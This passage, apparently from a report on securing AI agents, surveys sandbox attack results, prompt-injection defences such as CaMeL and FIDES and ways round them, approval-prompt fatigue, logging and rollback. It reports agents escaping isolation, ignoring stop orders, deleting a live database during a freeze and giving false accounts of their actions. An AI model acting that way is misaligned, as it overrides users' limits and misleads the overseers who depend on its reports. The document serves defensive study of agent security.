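Agents that people already run at home have much less protection than these designs provide. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, from TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tested four of them in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, connects to their files and accounts, and can install extensions written by strangers. IronClaw is a rewrite with security as its main goal, Nanobot is a version with very little code, and NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

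The researchers wrote sixteen attacks, each aimed at a protection that an operating system normally provides. In some, the attacker was a person already allowed to message the agent. In others, the user had installed a malicious extension. The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine that they reset before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did, since the agent's own account might be wrong. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

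| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The totals differ because some attacks relied on features that an agent didn't have. IronClaw owes part of its low count to this.

Sandboxing stopped most of the attacks it was meant to stop, such as stealing stored passwords or rewriting the agent's code. All five of these attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, but only one succeeded against NemoClaw, which is the same agent inside a sandbox. Most of the other attacks still succeeded against NemoClaw because they took place inside the sandbox, between users or between extensions. All four agents let one user read another's conversations and would send messages to people who had never contacted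 them, and none had any protection against either.

Most of these tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Pirch and colleagues' smaller set of tests on other models suggests that the choice of model can matter a good deal for OpenClaw, although they conclude that it makes little difference to many of the attacks. With GPT-5.5, only five of the sixteen attacks worked on OpenClaw, but the researchers hadn't adapted the attacks to that model. On IronClaw, six attacks worked with GPT-5.5 and seven with Qwen3.5. A cautious model can evidently make up for some missing protection, though an attacker may still get past it with better wording.

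### Configuration and shared services

Nanobot blocked every sandbox attack with its sandbox turned on, but most of its users may never turn it on. The sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. The researchers enabled it because the project's documentation recommends doing so. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed once because of small mistakes, one of which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration. Pirch and colleagues argue that users can't be expected to know which settings matter, so agents should be secure as installed. Windows XP's firewall made little difference for the same reason until Microsoft turned it on for everyone.

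Even a correctly configured sandbox limits only what an agent can reach directly. If the agent can send requests to a service outside the sandbox, it may be able to use whatever access that service has. Sandboxes that share a service may also not be isolated from each other. The security boundary therefore has to include every such service, and many of them are large, general-purpose programs not designed to withstand a hostile client.

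In 2026, OpenAI agents got past their isolation during internal tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running with some of their safeguards switched off. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

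Some critics conclude from incidents like these that no sandbox will contain a sufficiently capable model, because the model will eventually find a flaw in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI incident shows a boundary with gaps, including in shared services, and doesn't show that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading of one incident, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Every large system has had gaps, and each gap is more dangerous when a model can search for it at little expense than when only skilled people were looking.

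The paper's better argument is that engineers can fix limits outside the model more reliably after a failure. They can remove the rule that allowed the harmful request, and if the checking code is correct and nothing else changes, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse everything it refused before.

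## Keeping instructions apart from the data an agent reads

A reference monitor can block a harmful tool call, but the agent may still follow a hostile email's instructions for the rest of its task. Engineers have twice before had to fix systems that treated incoming data as instructions, and both fixes are now standard.

### No-execute memory and prepared statements

When the Morris worm overflowed the finger service's memory, the processor ran part of the worm's text as code. No-execute memory now prevents this, because text from the network has to go into a writable region and the processor does not run anything stored there.

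Attackers found a way around part of this protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that they can send the processor to useful code already in the program. No-execute memory stops them from adding instructions, but not from choosing which existing ones to run.

Databases had a similar weakness. Suppose a web shop lets customers look up their orders by name. The shop's program pastes the name between quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the language most databases use:

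```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ann'
```

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. His first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders. This attack is SQL injection, and the repair is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the name separately:

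```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the question mark, so it looks for a customer whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This works whatever the attacker types. However, the placeholder can hold only a value, so it doesn't help a program that has to let outsiders choose the table or the operation.

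### Why a prompt has no placeholder

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, because both come from combining trusted text with untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks her mail agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. The harness puts its standing instructions, her request and the emails into one context. One email tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send her newest message to an outsider.

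The harness could put markers around the emails, as the Spotlighting defence does, but the markers become tokens in the same sequence as everything else. A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so the markers only change how likely the model is to follow instructions in an email. The model has no equivalent of a database's parser, which gives every part of a command a fixed role before anything runs.

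Programmers also have no special character to filter out, because any ordinary sentence in an email can be an instruction. In the web shop, the attacker needed a quotation mark to break out of the space reserved for a name.

Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of separating instructions from data inside a model, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid needing one by separating instructions from data in ordinary code around the model.

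### CaMeL writes the plan first

Both systems build on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split an agent into two models. The privileged model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the privileged model write its whole plan as a short program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a small task: find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him when a meeting starts. The plan might look like this:

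```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL then handles the task in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tools' descriptions. It never sees the messages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the messages in a variable, with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
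3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address, which inherits the messages' label.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message telling the agent to delete the channel. The quarantined model might follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no line that deletes anything. The program's structure was fixed before the hostile text arrived, as it is in a prepared statement.

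A cleverer attacker posts a false address for Bob. The program runs as written and sends the message to the attacker. Only the labels can prevent this. They are part of information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where it may go. Security researchers have studied it since the 1970s. A policy might refuse to send messages to any address from an untrusted source. That would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, so the user would have to supply the address or let the agent look it up in a trusted directory.

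### FIDES decides as it goes

CaMeL has to plan every step in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, while FIDES controls what data that model receives.

Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system combines data *x* and *y* into *z*, the result is untrusted if either source was, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

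readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check her three newest emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if it finds one.

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The emails are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
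2. The planning model has a quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request. The answer can only be true or false.
3. The planning model looks at this answer.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, still without seeing its contents. FIDES checks the labels before the call goes through.

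FIDES can enforce two basic policies at the last step. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The true-or-false answer is also untrusted, but a policy can make an exception for it because an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit, too little to hold new instructions.

The planning model in FIDES can also read the emails in full, which CaMeL's privileged model cannot do. From then on, FIDES treats the planning model's context as untrusted and blocks any action that requires a trusted context.

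FIDES stops the agent from copying secret data to the wrong reader, but somebody who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about that data. A colleague who sees a new calendar event, for example, could guess that an email had asked for a meeting. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would forbid most useful actions once the agent had read anything secret.

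### Security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent and Sapien, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
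| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. The variables usually let the agent do more work under those checks, because the planning model's context stayed trusted for longer. They didn't help on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools in an untrusted context. An ordinary agent could do as much without them, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o.

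The zeros come from a test in which the labels were right by construction, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In a real company, somebody has to decide which data to trust, and FIDES won't stop an attack that comes through a source wrongly labelled as trusted. But if the labels and policies are right, its protection doesn't depend on how the attack is worded, unlike that of any defence that relies on a model to recognise attacks. The test also left out the restricted true-or-false answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

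CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended system. New attacks generated by the *AutoDojo* (2026) benchmark rarely succeeded against CaMeL. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as much slower than defences that filter text or add a warning to the prompt, because it must write a program, run it in a restricted interpreter and send untrusted text through a second model.

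In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss from such defences at up to 30 percent of completed tasks on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the undefended agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, whereas many commercial agents ask a person before every action with consequences. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

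### Improvements in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built on this argument with Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model receives the labels and policies and can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, so that it is treated as trusted for the task. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced interventions overall by a factor of up to 1.9. But one endorsement covers the whole email, so if the user overlooks a hostile line in it, the agent can act on that line as if she had written it.

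Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and uses a model checker, which explores every path through the diagram, to look for policy violations. For example, a company's policy might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT finds the faulty path at the start and returns it to the privileged model, which can add the approval step. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

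Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a weakness that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent has the records summarised and pastes the summary into a sentence such as "Send this summary to Julie". It gives that sentence to a third agent, which can send messages. The third agent's privileged model treats the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, so it writes a plan that also emails the outsider.

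Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the coordinating agent repeated the web shop's mistake by pasting untrusted text into a command. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which, like a prepared statement, sends the instruction and the summary through separate channels. The second agent's privileged model receives only the instruction. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

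Agents that operate a screen are a harder test, because they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts, though a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

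The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and a FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. FIDES used far more tokens because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can steer an agent without changing its plan. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The plan had a branch for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Attackers get around no-execute memory in a similar way, by choosing instructions that are already there instead of adding new ones. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, stopped only some versions of the attack. Labels don't help much here either, because it is hard to write a policy for a click without knowing what is under it.

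### Instructions an agent should follow

Critics can argue that these designs make agents much less useful, because agents often need instructions from other people's text, such as a tool's documentation or a checkout page's login prompt. In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, an agent asked to summarise one issue discovers that it depends on another and summarises both.

AgentDojo hardly tests whether an agent can adapt to what it reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues used a looser definition, counting any task where the right actions depend on what the agent reads, and still found only about a fifth. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction it finds in the data.

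AgentDyn has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Each requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

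CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models because it finalized its program before the agent had read the instructions it needed. DRIFT also plans first but can approve some changes later, and it completed 12 to 37 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Two filters that look for instructions in outside text also did badly because they blocked helpful instructions along with the attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 55 percent of tasks, but 9 percent of attacks against it succeeded.

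These results exaggerate the problem for an ordinary mix of work, because Li, Wen and colleagues wrote every task to require replanning. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out the kind of help that Prudentia depends on. The comparison did not include FIDES. Even so, an agent that can't log in when a checkout page requires it is of little use for shopping.

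The objection therefore holds for open-ended work, as some designers of these defences concede. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write, in a 2025 paper on secure designs for agents that Willison quotes, that their designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

### How browsers contain outside scripts

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the instructions an agent finds to dynamically loaded code, such as the scripts a news site loads from other companies to show adverts and videos.

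Browsers use several mechanisms to control where scripts come from and what they can reach, rather than trying to judge whether a script is malicious. Agents have at best a weak equivalent of each mechanism.

| Browser mechanism | What it does | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Lets a site list the addresses from which its pages may load scripts | A list of sources allowed to give instructions, which nobody can easily write before the task |
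| Same-origin policy | Stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages | Labels by website or sender, which blur once a model has read several sources |
| Sandboxed frame | Confines outside content, such as an advert, to its own part of the page | Training the model to rank some instructions above others, which works only most of the time |
| Subresource Integrity | Rejects a script that has changed since the developer approved it | Signed documentation, which shows who wrote an instruction but not that it is safe |

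These mechanisms have limits too. A script that a site includes directly, outside a sandboxed frame, runs with the site's own rights, so a compromised supplier can still do a lot of damage. But the site's owner chose that supplier and can remove it, whereas a user who gives an agent a vague request has not chosen the agent's sources and often wants the agent to find them.

Agents therefore lack known sources and dependable confinement, the two main things a browser's security relies on. The harness can easily label a paragraph with the website it came from. But when the model reads that paragraph along with ten others and proposes an action, nobody can reliably tell which paragraphs influenced it, so a careful system has to give the action the labels of all eleven. After a few steps, everything the agent produces has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

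Researchers are looking for ways to narrow those labels. They could remove a paragraph, run the model again and see whether it still proposes the same action. They could also estimate how much each source contributed to the action, or trace the influence inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats all three as research directions. The estimates would have to stay accurate even when an attacker writes text designed to look uninfluential.

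### What these designs can and cannot do

CaMeL and FIDES work best when untrusted text supplies only the contents of an action, and poorly when the text has to determine which action the agent takes. Prepared statements in SQL have a similar limit, since they can accept a customer's name but not a new command.

| Task | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails to a colleague | Yes | Yes |
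| Summarise three emails for a colleague | Yes, but an email can distort the summary | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | Yes, if the plan has a branch for it | Yes, if the policy accepts a true-or-false answer from untrusted text |
| Do whatever an email asks | No | Only actions allowed in an untrusted context, unless a person approves more |
| Follow a website's unexpected instructions at checkout | No | Usually not without a person's approval |

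The task of saving every recent mention of a product launch fits these designs fairly well. The plan searches the employee's mail, has the quarantined model write the summary and saves the result. A hostile email can make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't add a step that sends her files to a stranger. If the details are behind a link, CaMeL can open it only if the privileged model included that step in the plan. The email's author then chooses which page the agent visits, and a policy has to prevent the web address from carrying out the employee's data, as the image address did in the attack on ChatGPT's memory.

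## Approval before an action, and records and reversal after it

When no rule in FIDES or Progent settles whether to allow an action, a person can decide. Many commercial agents began with a simpler version, in which the user sees each command and clicks "allow" or "deny". This needs no labels or policy language, so it is the easiest protection to add to an agent. But it becomes less effective over time, because people who see many harmless requests stop reading them.

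### Vista's prompts and repeated login requests

Microsoft learned this from User Account Control (UAC), the permission prompts it added in Windows Vista. Even an administrator's programs ran with ordinary rights, and when one needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. In *User Account Control*, a Microsoft blog post from the development of Windows 7, Fathi reports that home administrators approved 89 percent of the prompts. In one lab study, only 13 percent of participants could explain specifically why they were seeing a prompt. The approval rate rose to 91 percent after Vista's first service pack, although by then prompts appeared in a third of sessions instead of half.

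Users had started most of the programs that needed approval themselves, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they were careless. Schneier on Security's *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security* (2009) attributes the approvals to false alarms, which made up almost all of the warnings, and to the fact that nothing bad happened to users who ignored them.

For Windows 7, Microsoft compared people who saw every User Account Control (UAC) prompt with people who saw only some. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports no meaningful difference in how often malware got onto the two groups' machines. UAC had a clearer effect on developers, who rewrote programs that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Agents are unlikely to see a similar drop, because an agent composes new commands for each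 task and no developer can go back and fix them.

Attackers can also exploit the habit of approving. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone when someone logs in with her password. In 2022, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password kept trying to log in until the contractor accepted a request. Weinert (2022) says in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1 percent of people accept such a request on the first try, so an attacker with a thousand stolen passwords could expect about ten acceptances from one request each. Entering a code from the login screen is safer, because a person who isn't logging in has no code to enter. NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often also teach people to approve by habit.

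### What people approve when an agent asks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

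Most of those prompts were for harmless commands, so the company also ran a test with dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's reviewing model, a classifier, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

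Anthropic published these results to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. A developer responsible for her employer's database would probably refuse more often. But the low stakes don't explain the fall within sessions, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

Reviewers of finished work show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not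 simply become more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

People without a software background also have trouble judging which actions to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action one by one allowed 40 percent of these excessive actions. A second group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

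Some of those approvals were reasonable. The extra action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. But the prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, so clearer wording alone evidently doesn't make people limit an agent to its task.

### Asking less often

A sandbox can replace many permission prompts because the agent doesn't need approval for what it does inside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can freely change files in the project folder and contact approved servers. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal testing, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 percent.

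*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted approval prompts on 112 simple file tasks. The test program always chose "don't ask again" where it could. Claude Code needed an average of 0.9 approvals per task, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, needed 0.4.

"Don't ask again" also reduces prompts, but it can grant far more permission than the user intends. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file, and Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can change. According to Anthropic, 43 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

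Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people give that one decision more thought. However, a plan may include the step "run the formatter" without listing the files the formatter will delete. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that products tend to give users the most information in prompts to approve plans or file edits, and the least in prompts to approve individual commands, which are the most common kind of prompt.

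The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is the most ambitious replacement for human approval. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. In an early test on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes the classifier as an alternative to running the agent with no checks, and advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

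A person's attention is best saved for decisions where she knows something the software doesn't, or where a mistake would be hard to repair:

- The action can't be undone, as when an agent reads out a secret key or deletes the only copy of a file.
- It affects other people or shared systems, for example through a payment, a public post or a change to a live database.
- It would increase the agent's own permissions or switch off its monitoring.
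- The request doesn't identify the target. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

The approval prompt should describe the action's effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the prompt also show whether the user could recover from a mistake. It also points out that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one command may not stop them from deleting a file.

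### What a log must contain

Suppose the employee's mail agent has forwarded a contract to an outsider after reading a hostile email. An ordinary mail log would contain the sender, the recipient and the time, but an investigator would need much more to find out what went wrong.

| Question | What to record | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's identifier, its software version and the model that answered | The mail agent, not the employee |
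| For whom? | The user, and any agents that passed the task along | The employee, directly |
| Under what authority? | The token's permissions, the policy in force, the decision and its reason, and any approval | A token for sending mail, with no limit on recipients |
| On the basis of which input? | The request, the standing instructions and every document in the context, with its source | Her request for a summary, and the hostile email |
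| What happened? | The exact tool call and the service's reply | One message sent, with the contract attached |

If a person approved an agent's action, the log should include the text they saw. Otherwise, a click to approve an unreadable one-line command will look like informed consent.

An agent can't be the only source for the record of its actions. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in 11 percent. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. The log therefore has to come from the harness, the kernel or the service, and be stored where the agent can't write to it.

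Context is the hardest part to record, because harnesses often shorten it during long tasks. Sharma and Shah propose storing the list of retrieved documents and, when a program summarises them, both the originals and the summary. An investigator can then check whether an instruction was still in the model's context when it acted. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the context.

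Such a log contains confidential mail and may become a target. Sharma and Shah would let companies delete the contents under a fixed policy while keeping proof of the deletion. An investigator may then know that the agent read a certain email but not what the email said.

### Why a replay may turn out differently

If a developer reruns the mail agent a week later to study the failure, it may summarise the mail correctly and forward nothing. The model may generate different words, the provider may have updated the model, and the inbox has changed. If the failure recurs, the agent may send the contract a second time.

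Yan measured this instability by having a model sort 20 tool descriptions by the tools' consequences, ten times each. The ten clear descriptions got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels across runs. Replay may therefore be least dependable in ambiguous cases, which are the most likely to need investigating.

Engineers can get around this by recording the model's outputs and the tools' results as well as the inputs. In a replay, the harness uses the stored outputs and results at each step instead of calling the model or the tools. The ordinary code then makes the same decisions as before, without sending anything. A developer can also change the policy and check whether the new one would have blocked the forwarded contract.

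This kind of replay reproduces what happened but doesn't explain why the model chose to forward the contract. To investigate that, the developer can run the model on the saved context a hundred times, with the tools disconnected, and count how often it tries to forward the contract, then repeat the test without the hostile email. If forwarding drops from 30 runs to none, the email is very likely the cause. But she needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

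### Cutting off access during a task

A user can't count on stopping an agent by telling it to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had instructed it to "confirm before acting", and continued after she told it to stop. Her order to stop was only more text for the model to process, so a dependable stop has to work through the harness or the agent's credentials.

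An agent with a short-lived token can keep acting until the token expires, even after its owner decides to withdraw access. If the token has *L* seconds left and the agent acts every *s* seconds, the agent can take about *L*/*s* more actions. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions on a fresh one-hour token and 60 on a five-minute one. A service could instead check every request with the authorization server, which would stop the agent almost at once but slow each request and make the service depend on that server.

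AIMS suggests that systems send each other alerts in emergencies, which is a compromise. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile is a standard for sending these alerts. They work only if both sides support the standard and the service acts on the message. The standard predates current agents but suits them well because it doesn't depend on why access ended.

Requests that an agent has already sent can still go through after its owner shuts it down. For example, a hotel may confirm a room that a travel-booking agent requested before the shutdown. Sharma and Shah want fixed clean-up rules that cancel outstanding requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final log entry. Where a request can't be cancelled, the system should record how to make up for its effects.

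The order of these steps matters because if the system revokes the hotel token first, it may no longer be able to cancel the booking. A separate clean-up program could hold a token that permits only cancellations. The program would also have to look for things the agent left behind, such as a scheduled job or a mail-forwarding rule, which can keep working after the agent's access ends.

### Undoing what an agent did

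Steinder and Franke's division of actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones determines what recovery can achieve.

| Action | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has an earlier version | Restore that version | Later changes may be lost |
| Paying for a flight | Cancel it and request a refund | Possible fees, and a delay |
| Sending a confidential email | Send a correction or ask for deletion | The recipient may have read it |
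| Revealing a secret key | Replace the key | Anything a thief did before that |

A refund is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Databases and business software have used compensating actions for decades, and agents can use them too. But an agent that can issue refunds can also pay out money by mistake, so compensating actions need their own limits. A user can't unsend an email after delivery, but a mail system can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that the user can withdraw them.

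Backups and version histories can restore files if they exist and the agent can't destroy them. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover. The share in everyday use is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about a file they restored in a minute. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, protects less than many of them assume because it tracks only selected files and keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

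Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent works with the changed files as usual, but the originals stay as they were until the user commits the changes. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

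The researchers tested this on eleven tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. The user could still reject those changes in the final review. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, people might approve the final changes without reading them, as they do other things.

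### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

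Lemkin had asked for approval before every change, but only in the text the model read. An enforced approval prompt would have been worthwhile, because a command that empties a live database is rare and destructive. The prompt would have needed to name the database and the number of records at risk. If it had shown only the command, he might well have clicked "allow" after approving dozens of harmless ones.

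The agent's explanation afterwards was that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, because it is only text the model generated about its own earlier output. A proper log would contain the exact command, the credential that allowed it, and the model's context at that moment, which would show whether the freeze instruction was still there.

Revoking the agent's access after the deletion would have protected whatever was left, but a single command had already done the main damage. Withdrawing its permission to write to the production database at the start of the freeze would have helped much more, because the database would then have enforced Lemkin's instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, which gives similar protection all the time.

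The rollback worked because Replit kept earlier states of the database and the agent had not destroyed them. Lemkin also had to disregard what the agent told him about the rollback. Backups for an agent's work should therefore be protected by a credential the agent doesn't have, and the user should be able to find the restore button without asking the agent. Even then, a rollback loses whatever customers entered after the last saved state, and it can't recall messages the application has sent them.

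## Whether to adapt the existing systems or replace them

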